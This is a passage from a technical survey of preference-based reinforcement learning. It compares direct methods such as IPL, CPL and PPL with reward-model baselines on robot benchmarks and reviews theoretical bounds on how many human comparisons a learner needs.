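Unlike CPL, IPL assumes that people compare partial returns, and it still uses reinforcement learning. It also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Without the penalty, Q could keep growing during training, because adding 1 to every reward would raise Q by 100 (with γ = 0.99) but wouldn't change the predicted answers. Removing the penalty lowered the score on one Hopper dataset from 74 to 10.

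### What the developers reported

Hejna and his colleagues compared both methods with a baseline that fits a reward model and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL learns from recorded data without running the robot.

The IPL experiments used human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. Across eight walking and object-handling datasets, IPL averaged 79.2, the two-stage baseline averaged 83.7, and training on the real reward averaged 81.5. Most of the difference between IPL and the baseline came from one Hopper dataset.

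Kim and colleagues had reported an average of 67.6 for the same kind of baseline. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the improvement to careful tuning and to training on shortened copies of the clips. These implementation details mattered more here than whether the method had a separate reward model.

They also used a simulated teacher on five Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. The average success rates were as follows:

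| Answers | Reward model and IQL | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 63% |

IPL's results also varied less between runs at three of the four sizes. Its networks had 20% fewer parameters than the baseline's.

The savings were larger for CPL. When learning from images, it trained in 10.2 hours on one graphics processor and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the baseline. Hejna and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. A simulated teacher compared segments by their regret, as CPL assumes teachers do.

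With 10,000 separate comparisons, CPL did better than the other methods on five of the six tasks when the input was a list of positions, and about as well as the two-stage baseline on most tasks when the input was images. Its advantage was larger when the teacher compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million pairs in total. Even an efficient sorting method would need around 25,000 answers to rank that many segments.

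Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use to train language models with a reward model. It did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of experience. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* claims that its method does about as well as PPO or better, with almost no tuning.

The tests of CPL with human answers used much less data, again from Kim and colleagues:

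| Dataset | Human answers | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Because they had so few answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained another network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs. Training still took two stages, although this network isn't a reward model in the usual sense because it doesn't score single steps. They suspect that CPL did poorly on the second dataset because one person had answered all the questions using a fixed set of rules.

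### Datasets on which almost any reward works

The scores in the last table may not show how well each method learned the preferences. The recordings come from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in these datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained policies as usual, with three runs per dataset:

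| Dataset | Real reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 |

When every reward is zero, the algorithm copies the recorded actions, which is called behaviour cloning. If a fairly good policy produced the recordings, the copy will also be fairly good. In the maze, the recorded agent travelled to random places, so copying it doesn't help much in reaching a particular goal.

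The two Hopper datasets in this table also appear in the comparisons of IPL and CPL, so a method could do well on them without learning what people prefer. Low scores are more informative because they suggest that a method learned something harmful. Shin and colleagues used a different training algorithm, so uninformative rewards might do less well with IQL. The simplest check is to include behaviour cloning as a baseline. Hejna and colleagues did this for CPL on Meta-World, which makes those results more convincing than the ones on D4RL.

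### Reasons to keep a reward model

A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has compared. Shin and colleagues used this to teach an agent to circle a maze counter-clockwise from recordings that contained no complete lap. They fitted reward models to a person's comparisons of short segments, scored every recorded step, and trained a policy that combined parts of different recordings. In another test, the recordings showed a cart moving at random, and the pole on it stayed upright for an average of 23 of 200 steps. The trained policy kept the pole upright for 111 steps.

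A reward model also allows training to continue after people stop giving feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people guided agents in real time in three visual tasks, and the agents then trained on the learned reward for another 15 to 50 minutes. Developers can also reuse the model for another task. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), reward models were trained on three Meta-World tasks and then used to label recorded data for a fourth, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

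Disagreement among several reward models can show which questions are worth asking. Shin and colleagues compared choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random on five tasks where the reward clearly mattered, using a simulated teacher and three runs each. Disagreement did better on four of the tasks. In the smaller maze, it reached 94% of the performance of training on the real reward, against 78% for random questions.

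Supporters of direct methods can reply that the policy already contains a reward model. The subtitle of *Direct Preference Optimization* is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and DPO's formula can score any new answer by comparing its probability under the trained and original models. IPL can compute the reward of a new step from Q and V, and can also train on recordings that nobody has compared. CPL predicts an answer for any pair of segments, so a program could train several policies and ask people about the pairs on which their predictions differ.

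Reuse is harder for CPL, because an optimal advantage, like a value, may be wrong once the environment changes. It is also unclear how accurate the implied scores are on unfamiliar behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to such behaviour compared with an explicit reward model.

A direct method can also keep collecting answers about its latest behaviour instead of scoring that behaviour itself. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Meta-World tasks. The method did about as well as PEBBLE with 8.8% of PEBBLE's parameters and no early exploration phase, but the results depended heavily on which pairs the program asked about.

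*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports another success for direct training, using a transformer that adapts to new tasks from examples in its input. On a Meta-World reaching task, the transformer outperformed a similar model trained with real rewards and labels for the best actions. This shows that preferences alone can be enough, but the comparison didn't include a learned reward model.

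### Comparisons by other groups

Cho and colleagues developed PPL because they disagreed with how CPL scores an action. CPL assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, even if a poor policy produced the segment. Suppose a robot takes the correct turn and then wanders around. CPL gives the turn full credit, whereas PPL also accounts for how the robot's policy would continue. Using PPL therefore requires knowing which policy produced each segment, or guessing it from the recorded actions.

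They created new recordings for six Meta-World tasks and ran each method four times with a simulated teacher. The mixed datasets combined policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The average success rates were as follows:

| Dataset | Cloning preferred segments | Reward model and IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs compared | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies, one comparison per segment | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
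| Mixed policies, all pairs compared | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, one comparison per segment | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

CPL did worse than the two-stage baseline in 23 of 24 combinations of task and dataset, and on average did worse than cloning the preferred segments. This contradicts the original results. Cho and colleagues say their labels may have been noisier than Hejna's. But every method trained on the same labels, so noise would explain the reversal only if it hurt CPL more than the baseline.

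PPL had the highest average on all four datasets, so a direct method can beat a two-stage one. But PPL also used information that the other methods didn't, namely which policy produced each segment. When it had to estimate this instead, its performance fell slightly on the recordings from similar policies and much more on the mixed ones.

The second independent test of CPL used fewer answers. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, recorded four policies of different quality on each of ten Meta-World tasks. Their simulated teacher judged segments by how likely an expert policy was to take the same actions. By the formula at the start of this section, this amounts to judging by advantage, as CPL assumes. They also collected answers from ten people, each of whom made 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. The success rates are averages over ten runs:

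| Method | 50 simulated answers | 500 simulated answers | Human answers, Button Press | Human answers, Door Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46% | 57% | 45% | 74% |
| Reward model and IQL | 49% | 71% | 53% | 64% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% | 55% | 77% |
| CPL | 43% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| IPL | 46% | 60% | 48% | 76% |
| PAWS | 51% | 78% | 56% | 86% |

With 50 simulated answers, CPL and IPL did no better than behaviour cloning, which ignores the answers. With 500, CPL clearly beat cloning but did slightly worse than the two-stage baseline. The baseline also beat CPL on each of four locomotion tasks with 500 answers.

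One reason may be that CPL learns only from actions in the segments people compared. IQL can also use information about what follows an action, so an answer about one segment can affect the value of earlier states in other segments. This difference matters most when answers are scarce. The explanation would also fit Hejna and colleagues' finding that CPL usually improved when each segment appeared in more comparisons.

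PAWS is neither a purely direct method nor a standard two-stage one. It learns an advantage for each step, but uses only the total for the whole segment. It then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the same weight:

$$w(\sigma) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t \hat A(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

The parameter λ controls how strongly the policy favours high-scoring segments. With λ = 1, actions from a segment that scores 2 count 7.4 times as much as actions from one that scores 0. Using totals avoids the credit assignment problem.

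Taranovic and colleagues tested this idea by keeping the same learned advantage function but weighting each action by its own score instead. With 500 answers, the average success rate fell from 78% to 67% with a simple network and from 78% to 63% with a transformer. Both drops are much larger than the 3-point difference between CPL and the two-stage baseline, so in this study, how the program used its learned scores mattered more than whether it had a separate reward model.

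However, the recordings suited PAWS because each segment came from a single policy, so it was likely to be consistently good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a segment contains both good and bad actions.

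## How many comparisons are enough in theory?

Experiments show how many comparisons a method needed on a few tasks, while learning theorists try to prove how many it could need on any task that meets their assumptions. Such a proof has to allow for the hardest of these tasks, and it depends on a model of how the teacher answers.

### What the guarantees measure

Some proofs set an upper bound on the number of queries a learner needs to find a policy that is, with high probability, at most ε worse than the best one. With ε = 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 5%, the policy's return must be within 0.1 of the highest possible return in at least 95% of cases.

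Other proofs limit the cumulative regret, which is the total value the learner loses while it learns. In each round it runs two policies, π and π′, and the teacher compares one trajectory from each. After T rounds, the cumulative regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(V^* - V^{\pi_t}) + (V^* - V^{\pi'_t})}{2}$$

where V^π is the policy return of π and V* is the highest possible policy return. If the best policy earns 10 points and the two policies in a round earn 7 and 9, that round adds 2.

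Cumulative regret measures how much utility the learner loses while experimenting. It differs from the regret of a segment, which concerns the decisions in one clip. The teachers in this section all compare trajectories by their utility.

Cumulative regret matters when a bad run does harm, as in a clinical trial. A simulated robot does no harm when it falls over, so the number of queries matters more in that case. The two kinds of guarantee are related. If the regret after T rounds is at most c√T for some constant c, the average loss per round is at most c/√T, which drops to ε after c²/ε² rounds. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many rounds.

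### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee in the field. Their program works in small environments with a finite list of states and actions. It keeps a probability distribution over how the environment responds to each action, and another over the utility of each action in each state. One round goes as follows:

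1. The program draws one version of the environment and one set of utilities at random from its beliefs, and computes the policy that would be best if both were correct.
2. It makes a second, independent draw and computes a second policy.
3. It runs both policies, and the teacher picks the better trajectory.
4. It updates its beliefs about the environment from the transitions it saw, and its beliefs about the utilities from the teacher's answer.

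The random draws make the program explore. If it gives a policy a 30% chance of being the best, it draws that policy 30% of the time. As its estimates become more certain, both draws produce the best policy more often.

The program learns the utilities by linear regression. Let x be the difference between the two trajectories in how often they visit each state and action, and let y be ½ if the teacher preferred the first trajectory and −½ if he preferred the second. The estimated utilities are

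$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum y\,x, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum x x^{\top}$$

where λ keeps the estimates small when there are few answers. The program draws utilities from a normal distribution around this estimate, with a spread that shrinks as M grows.

Suppose the preferred trajectory has one more stride and one fewer stumble than the other, so x = (1, −1), and λ is 1. The estimated utilities are then 1/6 for a stride and −1/6 for a stumble. The variance of the difference between the two utilities falls to a third of its earlier value. The variance of their sum does not change, because this comparison gives no information about it.

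With S states and A actions, the regret eventually grows no faster than

$$S\sqrt{2AT \log A}$$

where T counts single time steps instead of rounds. RiverSwim, one of the test environments, has six states and two actions, so the formula gives about 10√T. That is 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 2,000 after 40,000, so the average loss per step halves.

The proof shows that the learner eventually reaches this rate, but not how long that takes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that the time could grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory.

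The proof also assumes that the chance of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage in utility. If each of 50 steps earns between 0 and 1 point, the advantage can reach 50 points, and the chance can't exceed 100% even then. A trajectory that is 10 points better therefore wins at most 60% of the time, which implies a very erratic teacher. In simulation, the method also worked with teachers that followed the Bradley–Terry model. It clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a similar algorithm that received the true rewards. Versions that used Gaussian processes instead of linear regression often did best, although Novoseller and colleagues had no complete proof for them.

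### A limit on the number of comparisons

Xu and colleagues proved limits that hold after a definite number of comparisons. They first had to deal with a problem familiar from Busa-Fekete's competing policies, that a policy can win most comparisons without having the highest return. Xu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that, if policy 1 has a higher return than policy 2,

$$P(\text{policy 1's trajectory wins}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + C_0 (V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2})$$

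for some constant C₀ above zero. This holds under Novoseller's straight-line rule. It also holds if nothing in the environment is random and the teacher errs at the same rate on every pair.

The method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it compares the available actions by taking each one and then following the best policy it has found for the later steps, much like Fürnkranz's rollouts. Without a simulator, the agent first has to reach that state, so the method uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there, with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving.

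With trajectories of H steps and returns between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{S}{\delta}$$

Any method needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons in the worst case, so a better method could save at most a factor of H² and the logarithm. Xu and colleagues also give a version that needs more comparisons but takes fewer time steps when ε is very small.

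These numbers are large even for tiny problems. For example, an agent can cross a 4-by-4 grid in six moves, going right or down each time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 660,000 comparisons before the constant, and the lower limit is about 3,200. Xu and colleagues experimented on such a grid with two to eight runs per state, which allows at most about 60 comparisons. When the teacher made almost no mistakes, the agent nearly always found the best path.

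The bound is so much higher because it has to hold for every environment of that size, including those where randomness makes it hard to tell which action is better, and for teachers who do little better than guess. The grid had no randomness. When the teacher often erred, results varied much more from run to run.

### Features instead of states

A walking robot with ten joint readings, each divided into ten levels, has ten billion states, so a bound that grows with the number of states, S, is of little use. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) instead describes each trajectory by d known features. It assumes that a trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of these features and that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model. A feature can describe the trajectory as a whole, such as its worst stumble, so the utility doesn't have to be a sum of step scores.

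If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, the regret after T comparisons is at most about

$$(\kappa + BW)\, d\sqrt{T}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. B is the maximum length of the feature vector and W that of the weight vector, so no trajectory can score more than BW. The remaining symbol, κ, is the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{P(1-P)}$$

for any pair of trajectories, where P is the chance that the teacher prefers the first.

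For two equally good trajectories, this value is 4. It rises to about 150 if their scores differ by 5, and to about 22,000 if they differ by 10, because the answer to an obvious question reveals little about the size of the difference. If one trajectory wins practically every time, it could be better by 10 points or by 20. Longer trajectories usually have a wider range of scores and so a higher κ, which is a theoretical argument for short clips.

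If the learner also has to discover how the environment responds, the bound becomes

$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH} + HS\sqrt{AdTH}$$

according to the paper's main theorem (its abstract gives a different expression). The number of states returns in the last two terms, which are the cost of learning the environment.

Pacchiano and colleagues keep every policy that could still be the best and run the two whose features differ most in directions where the weights are uncertain. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) applies the same idea to more general models of the environment and the preferences.

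Nobody knows how to find these two policies efficiently. A program can plan for an ordinary return one step at a time because the return is a sum over steps, but the distance between two policies' average features is not such a sum. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design*, point out that maximising this distance is intractable even in a small environment whose dynamics the learner knows.

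### Separating the questions from the reinforcement learning

In 2023, two groups divided the problem into separate steps. Zhan and colleagues have the agent collect trajectories before a person compares any of them, so the person doesn't have to be available while the agent explores. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult Than Standard RL?*, reduce preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their program turns comparisons into a reward and can pass it to any algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for a given reward.

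Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a similar reduction. Their basic algorithm fits the weights to the teacher's answers and, like Novoseller's, draws a random weight vector near the estimate. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy for the drawn weights, and the teacher compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The regret is at most about √(κd³T). This bound grows faster with d than Pacchiano's because the algorithm draws weights at random instead of searching for the most informative policies.

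For finding a policy within ε of the best, they compare a second version of their algorithm with the two methods of 2023:

| Method | Bound, without constants and logarithms | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² | Intractable search over policies |
| Wang, Liu and Jin | κ²d³ / ε² | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | κd³ / ε² | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

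In Zhan's bound, S²Ad doesn't contain κ, so it presumably measures the amount of exploration rather than the number of questions. With ten features, κ = 150 and ε = 0.1, Wang's bound is 2.25 billion and Schlaginhaufen's is 15 million.

### Waiting for a batch and asking about part of it

The basic algorithm needs an answer in every round, so training stops whenever the teacher is away. Many of the questions also tell the learner little. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore developed a version that collects pairs first and asks later:

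1. The program fits the weights to all the answers so far and trains a reference policy for them.
2. It draws random weights near the estimate, trains a policy for them, runs it alongside the reference policy, and stores the pair of trajectories without asking about it.
3. It repeats step 2 until the stored pairs would add enough information.
4. It picks the most informative pairs, and the teacher answers all these questions at once.

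The measure of information is the determinant of a matrix V, which has the same form as Novoseller's M:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^{\top}$$

Here x is the difference between the features of two trajectories. A larger determinant leaves a smaller range of plausible weights. Statisticians call a set of measurements that maximises the determinant a D-optimal design.

In the example with strides and stumbles, the determinant is 1 before any comparison and 3 after the comparison with x = (1, −1). A second comparison with the same x would raise it to 5. A pair in which one trajectory has one more stride and one more stumble, x = (1, 1), would raise it to 9, so the program chooses that pair.

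At each step, the program adds the question that raises the determinant most. This method reaches at least 63% of the best possible value on a logarithmic scale. The program stops once the chosen questions are as informative as asking about every stored pair once.

If the program waits until the determinant has doubled, the regret bound rises by only a constant factor, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of T. With ten features of moderate size, 10,000 rounds need at most about 170 batches.

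Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, any method whose regret grows like √T needs a number of questions proportional to T. Choosing which pairs to ask about can therefore reduce the number of questions only on easier problems.

They tested the algorithms on balancing a simulated pole, with a simulated teacher and ten runs each. Training lasted 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories per round, so no version could ask more than 150 questions. All versions did about as well as the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained with 4.9 million queries to the true reward. The version that selected its questions performed best and asked far fewer questions than the others.

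This is a promising result on an easy task, but the only comparison was with versions that queried every pair. A baseline that queried the same number of randomly chosen pairs would have shown whether the choice of pairs mattered or whether the other versions made more queries than they needed. The researchers also set the amount of random exploration with a simple formula that omits κ, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs.

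The determinant also ignores how predictable an answer is. Suppose each stride is worth 1 point. A pair that differs by ten strides can multiply the determinant by up to 101, while a pair that differs by one stride can at most double it. But the teacher would get the first pair wrong only once in 22,000 questions. Once the learner roughly knows what a stride is worth, the answer to the second pair gives about 43 times as much information about the exact value as the answer to the first. Weighting each pair by P(1 − P) would correct this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues chose the unweighted matrix because updating it takes less computation, and because κ would return in the regret bound anyway. Mutual information already accounts for how predictable an answer is.

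### Feedback on the whole trajectory or on each step

All these teachers judge complete trajectories, so the learner must work out which steps deserve the credit. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) examined how much more data this requires than a reward after every step. They mainly studied a learner that receives one reward at the end of each trajectory, and extended the result to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

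In many environments, the cost is small. Their learner finds a policy within ε of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where d now measures the complexity of the functions that the learner can fit. This is only about H times as many runs as a comparable method needs with a reward at every step. Comparisons have a bound of the same form, with a constant that depends on how reliable the teacher is.

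The coverability, C_cov, describes how widely the agent's behaviour can vary. If an agent can choose to end up in any of three rooms, sampling the rooms equally often gives each a third of the samples. For each room, some policy ends up there every time, which is three times as often, so the coverability is 3. If the agent ended up in the same room whatever it did, the coverability would be 1.

When behaviour can vary enormously, a learner that gets feedback only on whole runs can need far more of them. Chen and colleagues constructed a family of two-step tasks with fully known dynamics. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² runs, but if it sees only the total, the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

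A total can hide this much if the rewards of the two steps nearly always cancel out. Suppose one action earns 0.3 points and then loses 0.3, and another earns 0.1 and then loses 0.1. A learner that sees the reward at each step can tell the actions apart and look for a pattern, but one that sees only totals gets zero both times and has to keep trying until it finds one of the rare actions whose rewards don't cancel. Comparisons of whole trajectories contain even less information than totals, so they should have the same problem. Short clips avoid it if they show the two steps separately.

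Most methods since 2017 fit the reward model separately. Chen and colleagues show that a learner which does this and then explores optimistically using that model can get stuck where it never sees the data that would correct its mistake. In the worst case, it never finds a good policy. Their own algorithm chooses the reward and the value function together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. This requires a difficult optimisation, which they could simplify only for environments without randomness. In those environments, each step's reward is the difference between two predicted values, as in inverse preference learning.

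### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

The bounds that depend on d require someone to choose the features beforehand. Nine hand-made features were enough for Akrour's pole, but Christiano's Atari agents had to find their own features in 28,224 numbers per step. If each number counted as a feature, d³ alone would be about 22 trillion. A neural network's score isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, so most of these theorems don't apply to it. Chen's bound allows such models, but its assumptions about which functions the network can represent are hard to check.

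The learner also needs the correct formula for turning scores into answers. Suppose the teacher answers 10% of questions at random, as Christiano's team assumed. A learner that doesn't allow for this will estimate a score difference of 2.9 from the teacher's answers to an obvious question, whether the true difference is 5 or 50. More answers will make it more certain of the wrong number. It will still rank those two trajectories correctly, but it may misjudge how much extra speed makes up for a stumble.

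The proofs assume that the teacher's standards never change and that he makes only random errors, which average out over many questions. But a teacher who can't see the forces in a robot's joints overlooks them every time, so the learned utility function leaves them out. The proofs also don't cover a teacher who judges decisions instead of outcomes, as Knox's participants seemed to.

Finally, the tractable methods rely on an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward they give it. Such algorithms exist for small environments and for some with a simple linear structure. For robots, researchers use methods such as PPO, which usually work but have no such guarantee. When reinforcement learning failed on Akrour's bicycle task, for example, more comparisons would not have fixed the problem.
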